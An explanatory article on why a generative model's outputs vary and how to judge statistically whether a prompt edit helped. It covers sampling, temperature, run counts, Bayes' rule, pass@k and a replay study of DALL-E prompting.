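# Better prompt or lucky sample? How to tell whether a change to a prompt improved it

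## One prompt, many possible outputs

A prompt is the text a person gives a generative AI model to get an output, such as an answer, a summary, a computer program or a picture. Prompt engineering is rewording that text until the output is good. Most people do this by trial and error. They write a prompt, read the output, change a line and read the new output. If the new output is better, they credit the changed line.

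That inference can be wrong because a generative model can return a different output each time it receives the same prompt. A better second output may come from the edit or from chance. Telling the two apart takes some statistics, which depend on how the model produces an output from a prompt.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A shop might use a model to summarise customer complaints, with the prompt "Summarise this complaint in one sentence" followed by the complaint. The software splits this text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so that "return" has a different vector in a complaint about a kettle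 than in one about a train ticket. The model then uses the last vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, and T is a setting called temperature, then the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token, until it draws a token that marks the end. This drawing is what the field means by sampling.

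Suppose the summary has reached "The customer wants a" and only three next words have any real chance: "refund", "replacement" and "discount", with logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "refund" if the number is below 0.60, "replacement" if it is between 0.60 and 0.90, and "discount" otherwise. Other temperatures change the probabilities as follows.

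| Temperature | refund | replacement | discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability (0.36, 0.09, 0.01) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit. Some services also offer a setting called top-p. As Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* defines it, the software takes tokens from the most probable downwards until their probabilities add up to the chosen value, and discards the rest. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the shop's summary could never contain "discount".

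*Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, a 2026 review on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, explains why randomness is useful. Models that always choose the most likely token tend to write generic text and get stuck in loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely. Lower temperatures also did not make older models more accurate on the tests the review covers. On a 100-question multiple-choice exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy was flat between temperatures of 0 and 1, while the wording of its answers grew more varied. Above 1, accuracy fell, and near 1.6 the text became incoherent.

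Small chances of drawing a less likely token add up over a long output. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at every step, a 100-token answer would consist entirely of most likely tokens only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). An early difference also affects the rest of the output, because each token's probability depends on the tokens already drawn. If the model writes "replacement" instead of "refund" early in a summary, the rest of the summary will explain why the customer wants a new kettle.

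### The prompt as a point in latent space

Writers on prompting often describe it in terms of latent space, the space of vectors a model uses internally to represent text or images. Texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together in this space. In this description, a prompt corresponds to a point, and rewording the prompt moves the point.

François Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023) compares a prompt to a search query. It starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google model that assigned a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". Chollet argues that large language models contain millions of far more complex transformations of this kind, which he calls vector programs, and that a prompt retrieves one of them. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words about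 rewriting in a style locate the program, while Shakespeare and the poem are its inputs. Because the store of programs is continuous, a prompt that begins "Lyrically rephrase this text" retrieves a neighbouring program that behaves almost the same. A person's first wording may not retrieve the best program available, so Chollet describes prompt engineering as a search for the one that "empirically seems to perform best".

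This is a good reason to try several wordings. But the picture has a limit, which matters a great deal for judging an edit: the point in latent space fixes only a probability distribution over outputs. With the model and its settings held constant, the probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(output | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

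The user sees one draw from that distribution. Two prompts with nearly identical distributions can produce a brilliant answer and a poor one, and two prompts of very different quality can produce the same answer. Chollet's search requires comparing distributions, so reading one output per wording isn't enough.

Chollet offers the program store as one of several mental models. He mentions a more common one, in which a language model generates likely continuations, but finds it less illuminating. That model is arguably more useful for deciding whether an edit helped, because it already includes chance.

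### Image models

The same distinction holds for images. Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start from a grid of random noise. Over tens of steps, a neural network estimates which part of the grid is noise and removes a little of it, guided at each step by vectors computed from the prompt. A random number generator produces the starting noise, and a number called the random seed determines its output. The prompt "a red bicycle against a brick wall" makes a bicycle and bricks likely, but much of the composition depends on the starting noise. One seed may lead to a close-up of a wheel and another to a whole bicycle seen from across the street.

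If the software lets users set the seed, they can usually recreate a picture by keeping the prompt, seed, model and all other settings the same. But a repeatable picture is not necessarily typical of what the prompt produces. Someone who edits a prompt and keeps the seed still has only one sample from each version, even though both pictures started from the same noise. With another seed, the old prompt might have given the better picture.

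### Why outputs differ even at temperature 0

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, even though the software no longer chooses tokens at random. In one study that ICLR Blogposts cite, ChatGPT at temperature 0 gave inconsistent answers to identical requests on a significant share of programming problems.

The underlying reason is that floating-point arithmetic keeps a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses digits of the small one. The result therefore depends on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different logits.

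Rounding does not explain why the order changes from one request to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, rejects, for text generation, the common explanation that a graphics processor runs thousands of calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got results identical to the last bit every time. They also point out that the calculation from prompt to logits normally has no step where the finishing order matters.

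Their own explanation is batching. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, and the size of the group affects how the processor splits up its sums. The researchers multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed, though mathematically they should have been the same. The size of the group depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. ICLR Blogposts accept batching as the main cause on commercial servers but still call the finishing order the fundamental source. The 1,000 identical multiplications are hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for the ordinary running of a language model.

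A tiny difference in the logits usually doesn't change the output. But when two tokens are almost tied for first place, it can switch which one is ahead, and the rest of the text then builds on that token. Suiche's *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* describes an experiment in which the outputs agreed for 102 tokens before they diverged.

Thinking Machines also showed how to remove the effect by rewriting the low-level routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. This makes the model slower. In a benchmark reported in ICLR Blogposts, a task that took 26 seconds on a standard setup took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after further work. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so it is of little help to people who use a model through someone else's website or programming interface.

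### What users can still set

Developers often cannot set the temperature to 0 on the leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support a custom temperature or top-p. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from every request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which makes a temperature setting possible, but not on Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

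Anthropic has also restricted temperature on its newer models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, from November 2026, tells users to leave out temperature and the related settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already returned an error for any value other than the default. On Amazon's cloud service, temperature for Claude Fable 5.1 must be set to 1.0 or omitted, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Some older models still allow other temperatures. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) provide for them on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google Cloud's sample code for Gemini 2.5 Flash sets the temperature to 0.

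OpenAI introduced a random seed for text generation in November 2023, in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, but promised only a best effort at consistency. It warned of a small chance that responses would differ even when the seed, the settings and an identifier for the server configuration all matched. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* adds that longer responses generally vary more, even with a seed. OpenAI has since archived its instructions. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on the company's forum reported that the older of its two main interfaces marked the seed as deprecated and the newer one had no such setting.

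So a person who tests prompts on a current frontier model usually has to sample. The loss of repeatability matters less if the shop's customers will use the model at its normal temperature, because one repeatable output at temperature 0 would reveal little about the range of summaries they will get.

### When the model itself changes

The same prompt can produce a different distribution of outputs if the company hosting the model changes the model or the software around it. Sometimes the company announces this in advance. The name "chat-latest" in OpenAI's programming interface points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI moved it to a new version in June, August and October 2026. For steadier behaviour, OpenAI offers snapshots, which lock in a specific version, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*.

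A model's results can also change when its provider fixes a bug. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had tested an old prompt with images on the 24th and a new one on the 26th might have credited the new prompt with an improvement that came from the fix. Default settings can have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Anthropic notes that a developer who switches from one to the other without setting the level gets no error, but sees different costs, speeds and results.

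Users also suspect changes that they cannot confirm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that many users complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. Some guessed that Anthropic was saving computing power for other models. The company denied making any changes for that purpose, which leaves open whether it made changes for other reasons. The complaints alone cannot show whether the model changed, because some users of an unchanged model will also get several bad outputs in a row.

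### Runs, test cases and the success rate

If each output is one draw from a distribution, a claim that a prompt is good has to be about that distribution. A test case is one input and a way of scoring the output. For the shop, that could be one complaint and the rule that the summary must be a single sentence containing the correct order number. A run is one output generated from one prompt on one test case. A prompt's success rate is the share of runs that would meet the stated criterion if someone ran the prompt indefinitely.

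A prompt's success rate can only be estimated from a sample of runs. If 7 of 10 runs pass, the estimate is 70%, but another 10 runs might give 50% or 90%. More runs reduce the uncertainty, which is why researchers at the Wharton School put each of their questions to a model 100 times. The rate also depends on the model version, the settings, the criterion and the mix of test cases. A prompt may do well on short complaints about kettles and badly on long ones about deliveries, so changing the mix would change its success rate even if the prompt stayed the same.

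An overall success rate of 70% can also come about in different ways. The prompt might have a 70% chance of succeeding on every complaint, or it might always succeed on seven complaints in ten and always fail on the other three. Someone who reruns a single complaint will see the results vary in the first case. In the second case they will see the same result every time, and if the complaint is an easy one, they may conclude that the prompt never fails.

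## How chance alone makes an edit look effective

Suppose 100 people each have a prompt that succeeds 30% of the time, and none of their edits change that rate. Each person runs the prompt once and stops if the output is good. If it isn't, they edit the prompt and run it again, up to five runs in total.

Thirty people succeed on the first run. Of the remaining 70, 21 succeed after one edit, about 15 after two, 10 after three and 7 after four. So 53 people see their prompt fail, change it and then see it work, although none of the changes did anything. The other 17 never get a good output.

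The 53 probably ended on different edits. One may have added "be concise", and another may have told the model to take its time. Each can show a bad output from before the edit and a good one from after it. If they all ran their final prompts once more, only about 16 would get another good output, but people who stop when a prompt works don't do that extra run. Because they stop at the first success, they have run each version only once, with a failure for every earlier version and a success for the final one.

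### The arithmetic

A prompt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.3 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.168 = 0.832, or 83 people in 100. Of these, 30 succeeded on the first try. The other 53 succeeded after an edit and can report that it worked.

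A success rate of 30% is close to the worst case. With five runs and useless edits, the share of people who succeed only after an edit peaks at just over 53%, when the prompt works about one time in three. The share is 31% for a prompt that works 10% of the time, because most people never succeed, and 10% for a prompt that works 90% of the time, because most people succeed on the first run.

The number of success stories is also a poor guide to whether edits help. In every case in the table below, the starting prompt succeeds 30% of the time, but the edits can make it worse or better.

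| Success rate after any edit | Succeed at once | Succeed after an edit | Never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 41 | 29 |
| 30% | 30 | 53 | 17 |
| 60% | 30 | 68 | 2 |

Even when every edit cuts the success rate by a third, 41 people in 100 can report an edit that worked. The number who never succeed varies far more in proportion, from 2 to 29, but people who gave up have no successful edit to report.

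These figures assume that everyone has the same chance of success. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) drops that assumption by applying the formula to each problem separately and averaging the results. Suppose the prompt succeeds 10% of the time for half the people and 50% of the time for the other half, because their tasks differ. The average is still 30%, but only 39 people now succeed after a useless edit. If the prompt always works for 30 people and never works for the other 70, nobody succeeds after a useless edit. The argument therefore depends on how much outputs vary when the same prompt is run on the same task.

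The runs may not be independent. When people make their edits as follow-up messages in one long chat, each output depends partly on the earlier ones, so the model may repeat or avoid an earlier mistake.

### Regression to the mean

Many outputs can't be marked right or wrong but still vary in quality. Chance can make an edit look effective here too, because people usually edit after a disappointing output, and the next one may be better even if the prompt stays the same. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot, participants frequently blamed their own prompt when they didn't get what they wanted. Someone who thinks that way will reword the prompt instead of running it again.

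After a bad output, running the same prompt again will probably produce a better one. Imagine all the outputs a prompt could produce, ranked from worst to best. If the first output is a fraction u of the way up the ranking, a new output from the same prompt beats it with probability 1 − u. If we know only that the first output was below the median, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so it averages 0.25. An unchanged prompt will therefore beat a below-median output 75% of the time. If the first output was in the worst tenth, the unchanged prompt will beat it 95% of the time.

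When a user edits a prompt because an output was unusually bad, the next output will probably be better even if the edit did nothing, since an ordinary output is enough to look like an improvement. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect also works in reverse. Someone who edits a prompt after an excellent output will probably get a worse one next, and may wrongly conclude that the edit did harm.

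In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu (2026) describes how his coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision, kept contradicting his standing instructions. He added a note telling them to reread the instructions whenever the software had condensed a long session. The problem then seemed to fall from a few times a day to once every week or two. Luu allows that the note may have been a placebo and that he may just have been unlucky for a while before adding it. A fall that large would take a lot of luck, but people look for a remedy when a problem is at its worst, which is also when it is most likely to ease by itself.

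### How much one success proves

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Suppose the writer of an edit thinks there is a 20% chance that it raised the success rate from 30% to 60%, and an 80% chance that it did nothing. If the next output is good, the probability that the edit helped becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 33%

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an edit helped, and that the edited prompt produces a good output 60% of the time if it did and 30% of the time if it didn't. One good output doubles the odds that the edit helped, from 1:4 to 1:2, so the edit is still more likely to be useless than useful. Five good outputs in a row would raise the odds from 1:4 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. Each bad output multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

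| Good outputs in five runs | Probability that the edit helped |
|---|---|
| 5 | 89% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0 | 1.5% |

The writer has to count every run for this to work. Five good outputs chosen from a dozen are not five out of five.

The same calculation applies to edits that people discard. One bad output lowers the probability that an edit helped from 20% to only 12.5%. If the writer's initial guess of 20% was sound, one in eight of the edits discarded after a single failure would have doubled the success rate. So people who stop at the first good output lose some good edits as well as keeping useless ones.

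One success can be strong evidence that an edit helped if the old prompt almost never succeeded. Suppose the old prompt succeeded 1% of the time and a useful edit would raise that to 60%. A single good output then raises the probability that the edit helped from 20% to 94%. If the shop from the earlier examples adds "Write the summary in Welsh" and gets a summary in Welsh, it doesn't need 100 runs to know that the instruction had an effect, though it would need more than one to know how often the model will follow it. People usually argue about smaller changes, such as a polite phrase or a different order of instructions, where the old wording would often have worked too.

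People often draw conclusions from one output. *What's the Difference?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people without AI expertise overgeneralised from single examples. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), researchers do something similar in most evaluations, running the model once on a prompt and treating the output as the model's behaviour under that prompt.

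The blogger at blog.mastykarz.nl argues that one great result shows only that a prompt can work, and recommends running it several times. In his example, a prompt gives three good outputs in five runs, then five in five after he clarifies it. He considers this a substantial improvement, and it may be, but chance could also explain it. If the success rate was 60% both before and after the edit, five good outputs in five would still occur 8% of the time. If it was 80% throughout, they would occur a third of the time, and that rate could easily have produced the earlier three in five as well.

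Chance can also exaggerate a real effect. Luu tested "caveman mode", a popular set of instructions that makes a coding agent write very tersely. Its makers advertise cuts of 65% and 75% in token use. He asked GPT-5.5 to speed up a piece of code, with and without the instructions. After two runs of each, the average cost was $12.45 with caveman mode and $40.38 without it, a saving of 69%, which seemed to support the advertised figures. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, a saving of 26%. The code was probably slightly faster with caveman mode on this task, but the results were probably worse on two others. Luu concluded that it wasn't worth using.

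### Slot machines and game cartridges

Programmers and bloggers have made versions of this argument since at least 2023, often comparing prompting to gambling. They disagree about what users get wrong and whether the edits have any effect.

Sam Bleckley wrote about websites where people post generated images beside their prompts. Many of the prompts were enormous, and the pictures left out whole concepts from them, such as a mystical dragon. Bleckley called this a picture-making slot machine: people put a lot of interesting ideas into a prompt and pull the arm until they win a compelling image, which isn't really the one they asked for. Here the user also changes the criterion after seeing the result. "A picture I like" is much easier to get than "a picture with a mystical dragon in it", so a prompt can seem to work even when parts of it had no visible effect. Bleckley did not expect illustrators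 to become prompt engineers. In a passage quoted in Roblog's *Don't Fire Your Illustrator* (2023), Bleckley predicts that they will draw the core features of an image, let the model fill in details and then correct those.

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (2023), in *Prompt Engineering vs. Blind Prompting*, is more optimistic about prompting. He says little about luck and objects instead to "blind prompting", crude trial and error with little or no testing, which he thinks is all that many self-described prompt engineers do. He believes that prompting becomes a real skill once people test their prompts properly. In his example, a calendar app has to find the date in a note such as "Dinner with Alice next Tuesday at Taco Bell". The developer writes down a set of inputs with the expected answers, tries several prompts on all of them, and chooses one by weighing accuracy against cost.

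Hashimoto uses three inputs for illustration and recommends at least a dozen. A dozen is far better than one, but luck still affects the scores. If two prompts both have a success rate of 60% and each gets one run on each of 12 inputs, a gap of 20 percentage points between their scores is quite ordinary.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) goes further than Hashimoto and treats prompting as a way to study language models scientifically, alongside examining their internal workings. This is compatible with the argument from chance, because a scientist who studies a system with random outputs also has to observe it more than once.

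*the insight gacha*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about ideas rather than prompts. "Gacha" is a type of game in which players pay for random prizes, most of them common and a few rare. In the post's illustration, 100 attempts might yield 90 obvious ideas, 9 interesting ones and 1 brilliant one, and the user has to tell which is which. This adds a second source of error to the calculation, because an idea counted as a success may not be one. If a user recognises every brilliant idea but also mistakes 1 in 20 of the others for brilliant, about five in six of the ideas they judge brilliant won't be.

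Works on My Machine's *The Collective Superstitions of People Who Talk to Machines* gives the edits more credit, arguing that roles, examples, XML tags and other popular prompting techniques all work because any structured prompt beats a careless one. Each technique has its believers, whom the essay compares to owners of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console. When a game cartridge failed to start, they would blow on it, each in their own way. The blowing did nothing useful, but taking the cartridge out and putting it back gave the pins of the unreliable connector a new grip.

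If that is right, a favourite technique will look good when compared with no technique, but little different when compared with another one. The essay gives no measurements to support this claim. It describes the improvement as "screenshottably better", and a screenshot shows only one output. The cartridge story arguably fits chance better than structure. Blowing on a cartridge also meant reinserting it, just as testing an edited prompt means running the model again, so the second try alone could explain the improvement in both cases.

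Other writers focus on why the rituals spread. In *LLM prompt superstitions* (2025), the blogger ava recalls hearing that the words "Take a deep breath" make a model more thorough, and describes how a tip works one time and fails the next. The failure could be due to bad luck or a new version of the model, and the user can't tell which. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, compares having AI write large amounts of code that no human will read to gambling. She thinks both make people believe they influence the outcome more than they do. These are observations and analogies, and it takes experiments to show whether people really do learn the wrong lesson from a lucky output.

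### When it is enough to run the prompt again

None of this matters much to someone who needs only one good output and will recognise it. A person who wants a birthday poem can rerun the prompt until a poem is good enough, without knowing why that run succeeded. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which explains how a useless edit can look effective, here gives the chance of getting at least one good poem in k runs.

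Researchers who test models on programming call this quantity pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They gave Codex 164 programming problems, each with automatic tests to check the answer. With the same prompts, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it had one attempt at each and 70.2% when it had 100.

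The chance of success varied widely from problem to problem. If it had been 28.8% on every problem, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. On three problems that Chen and colleagues print as examples, a single attempt succeeded with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.005, even 100 attempts have only a 39% chance of producing a correct program.

Estimating pass@k takes some care, because nobody knows the true p. Suppose 3 of 10 runs pass and we want pass@5. Putting 0.3 into the formula gives 83%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased; on average it comes out too low. They instead consider every possible group of k runs among the n actually made, and work out what share of the groups contains at least one of the c correct runs:

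pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the 252 ways to choose 5 runs from 10, 21 include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that this works only if the n runs are independent attempts with the same prompt. It criticises people who enter into the formula the number of tests that one program passed, which measures something else.

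When outputs can only be ranked as better or worse, a related method is best-of-n, which generates n outputs and keeps the best. On average, the best of four ranks above 80% of what the prompt produces, and the best of nine ranks above 90%.

Both methods depend on being able to identify the best output. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Codex with extra training, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts and the automatic tests to pick out a correct program, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the program with the highest average token log-probability, it solved 44.5%. So without the tests, they kept only about a sixth of the gain from the extra attempts.

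Sampling can also get expensive. narthur's *AI as Slot Machine Programming* quotes a report that good AI-generated advertisements can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, which one maker of such videos calls "slot-machine pulls". A Coca-Cola Christmas advertisement apparently required more than 70,000 clips. A better prompt reduces the number of attempts needed. For a 95% chance of at least one good output, a person needs nine runs if the success rate is 30% and four if it is 60%. Whether the edit is worth the trouble depends on whether finding it takes more time and money than five extra runs. If the success rate is zero because the prompt leaves out information the model needs, only an edit can help. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the usual cause is a badly specified task or a faulty test.

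People who will reuse a prompt are in a different position. Each of the shop's customers gets one summary, and nobody generates five and picks the best. For this reason, Brooker (2026) objects to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. A 20-sided die has a 5% chance of landing on a given number in one roll, but a 99.4% chance of landing on it at least once in 100 rolls. A system that fails 95% of the time would therefore look excellent if it were tested with 100 attempts. Brooker accepts the measure for simple tasks with a reliable automatic check and no human waiting for the answer.

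When every run has to work, the relevant figure is the probability that all k runs succeed. Anthropic calls this pass^k, and it equals p^k, where p is the success rate of a single run. At a success rate of 75%, three runs all succeed only 42% of the time. Even at 95%, all 20 summaries in a batch will be good only 36% of the time.

The two goals can also call for different settings. Chen and colleagues found that one small model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given a single attempt, but at 0.8 when given 100, because the extra variety made it more likely that at least one program would be correct. The setting or prompt that produces the best single output in a large batch may therefore not have the highest success rate.

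### Rerunning until a fault disappears

People who know that outputs vary can make the opposite mistake and blame a real fault on bad luck. tianpan.co's *The Rerun Antipattern* (2026) describes engineers who see an AI feature fail, run it again, get a reasonable output and close the ticket. The cause may be an outdated record, a failed document search or two instructions that conflict only on certain inputs, and it will still be there for the next user.

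Suppose the shop's summaries give the wrong order number in 10% of runs. After one bad summary, the next will be fine nine times in ten, even if an edit to the prompt changes nothing. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error again, so two or three clean reruns are very little evidence that it is gone. If the error remained, the shop would send out about 100 wrong order numbers a day at 1,000 complaints a day.

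The post on tianpan.co argues that most such faults aren't random, and occur every time an input meets some condition. But if the condition depended only on the input, rerunning the same input would always reproduce the fault, and the engineer would notice. A rerun hides the fault only if something else changes too. For example, the software may have refreshed an outdated record, or an agent may have taken a different route that avoided the faulty step. The engineer can still miss a fault that depends only on the input if none of the tested inputs trigger it.

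The post accepts rerunning as a method if the engineer first writes down a hypothesis, such as that the citation step fails in about 30% of runs, and decides how many runs to do and what result would count against it. Before rerunning, it recommends examining the record of the failed run, including what the model received and what each tool returned. If the shop's database returned the wrong order number, the record of one failed run is enough to show it.

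An edit can hide a fault as effectively as a rerun. Luu, who built a program to play the board game Azul, looked at how other people had used Claude to build theirs. One program made a move so bad that no human beginner would have played it. Its author had Claude make several changes that prevented that move. The changes removed the one symptom that made the program's weakness easy to see, but they didn't fix the weakness, so the program kept making other bad moves.

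## What people learn from lucky and unlucky outputs

To find out whether people mistake luck for skill, researchers need to know how lucky each output was, which a single picture can't show. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) addressed this by running people's prompts again.

In December 2023 the researchers recruited people online and gave each one a picture to reproduce, such as a photo of a masked woman holding a basket of groceries. Participants typed a prompt, saw the resulting image next to the target and tried again, making at least ten attempts in 25 minutes. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image put them in the top fifth. The researchers analysed the first ten attempts of 1,893 people.

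Each participant used one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator, chosen at random: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting every prompt first. Participants didn't know which version they had. The researchers used CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into vectors, to score each image by how closely its vector's direction matched that of the target's vector. A score of 1 means the directions are identical. Average scores ranged from 0.67 for the hardest target to 0.89 for the easiest.

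### How the study scored luck

After the experiment, the researchers generated ten new images from each prompt (one passage of their appendix says 20) and compared the image the participant had seen with this new batch:

z = (s − m) / d

Here s is the similarity score of the image the participant saw, m is the average score of the new images, and d is the standard deviation of those scores, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose a prompt's new images average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A participant who saw an image scoring 0.84 had a z of 1 and was lucky. Another participant who saw a 0.84 from a prompt that averages 0.88, with the same standard deviation, had a z of −1 and was unlucky, though the two images were equally good.

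Jahani and colleagues counted an image as lucky if z was above 0.45, unlucky if it was below −0.45, and as expected otherwise. If the scores followed a bell curve, each group would contain about a third of the images. Since z compares an image only with others from the same prompt, good prompt writers should be no more likely than bad ones to get a high z. Any difference between the groups in what people did next should therefore be a reaction to luck.

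The measure is rough, though. The participants' images came from OpenAI's service and the comparison images came later from Microsoft's, so a difference between the two services could be mistaken for luck. Some scores were also extreme. The lowest, −21.9, would practically never occur on a bell curve. It may have come from a prompt whose new images were almost identical, which makes d tiny. The researchers excluded scores above 3 or below −3 from their linear models.

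### What people did after a lucky image

After a lucky image, participants kept more of their prompt than after an unlucky one. Their next prompt was more similar to the last and more likely to contain it word for word. It was also longer, but only by about 0.3 words for each additional point of z. Jahani and colleagues give no sizes for the other two effects.

Keeping a prompt after a good image can be reasonable, because a good image is some evidence of a good prompt. Participants couldn't see z, so even a perfect statistician in their place would have reacted partly to luck. It would be a mistake only if they reacted too strongly. To show that they did, the researchers would have needed to work out how much people should have changed their prompts, which they did not do. They call the habit intuitive but "potentially suboptimal".

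Participants also did better on the attempt after a lucky image than after an unlucky one. One likely reason is that they kept more of the prompt. In general, people who built on their earlier prompts scored higher than people who kept starting afresh, although after a poor result a moderate change worked best. An unlucky image may therefore lead someone to throw away a prompt worth keeping.

This result is less solid than the one about keeping prompts. When the researchers fitted linear models, they found no steady rise in later performance as luck increased. They suspect the relationship isn't a straight line. With the CLIP measure, the middle group also did not differ clearly from either the lucky or the unlucky group on the next attempt.

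The effect also didn't last. The luck of a participant's first image had no detectable influence on how they wrote the rest of their prompts, and almost none on how well they did. One of the researchers' many comparisons of performance reached p = 0.048, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 20. There is no sign, then, that an early lucky image left people with a lasting false belief. But these participants had to keep going, and every further image gave them a chance to correct a wrong impression, which someone who stops at the first good output doesn't get.

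### How much of the improvement was skill

The same experiment shows that people did learn something. DALL-E 3 users produced images closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users did, by 0.0164 on average, or about 0.19 standard deviations. That could be because DALL-E 3 is a better model or because its users wrote better prompts for it. To separate the two explanations, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on both models, ten times each, which they call a replay. The table shows how much the average similarity to the target differed from that of DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

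| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Changing only the model (top row) accounts for 51% of the total gain, and changing only the prompts (right-hand column) accounts for the rest. Luck with individual images can't explain much of the gain, because each prompt's score is an average over ten images. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words probably described more of the picture.

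On DALL-E 2, however, the same prompts had no detectable advantage (p = 0.56). They were better prompts for DALL-E 3 only.

The half credited to prompts is less certain than the half credited to the model (p = 0.024, against less than 0.00000001), partly because it compares prompts by different people. GPT-4 also changed 59% of the prompts in the group that was supposed to have none rewritten. OpenAI's system normally had GPT-4 rewrite every prompt for DALL-E 3, and the researchers could only ask it not to.

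In the group where GPT-4 rewrote prompts freely, 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3 disappeared. GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target or changed what the participant meant. The rewriting also made it harder to learn from the results, since participants were judging their own words by images made from GPT-4's.

People improved during the session as well. Average similarity rose by about 0.0011 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL-E 3. Over the nine attempts after the first, the DALL-E 3 gain adds up to 0.019, which is more than the average gap between the two models. The researchers also report that participants' best attempts beat their first ones, but this is weak evidence of learning, because the best of ten scores can't be lower than the first, even for someone who writes prompts at random.

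The second attempt went worse than the first in both groups. Many participants wrote as if the model remembered their first prompt, although they had been told in the instructions that it didn't. By the third attempt most had stopped doing this, and the scores recovered. A mistake that spoils nearly every image is easy to learn from, but an edit that helps slightly more often than it hurts is much harder to judge from ten images.

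People who often used generative AI did worse on average than people who rarely did, and so did frequent programmers. These correlations may have other causes, but they don't support the idea that regular use alone makes someone good at this task.

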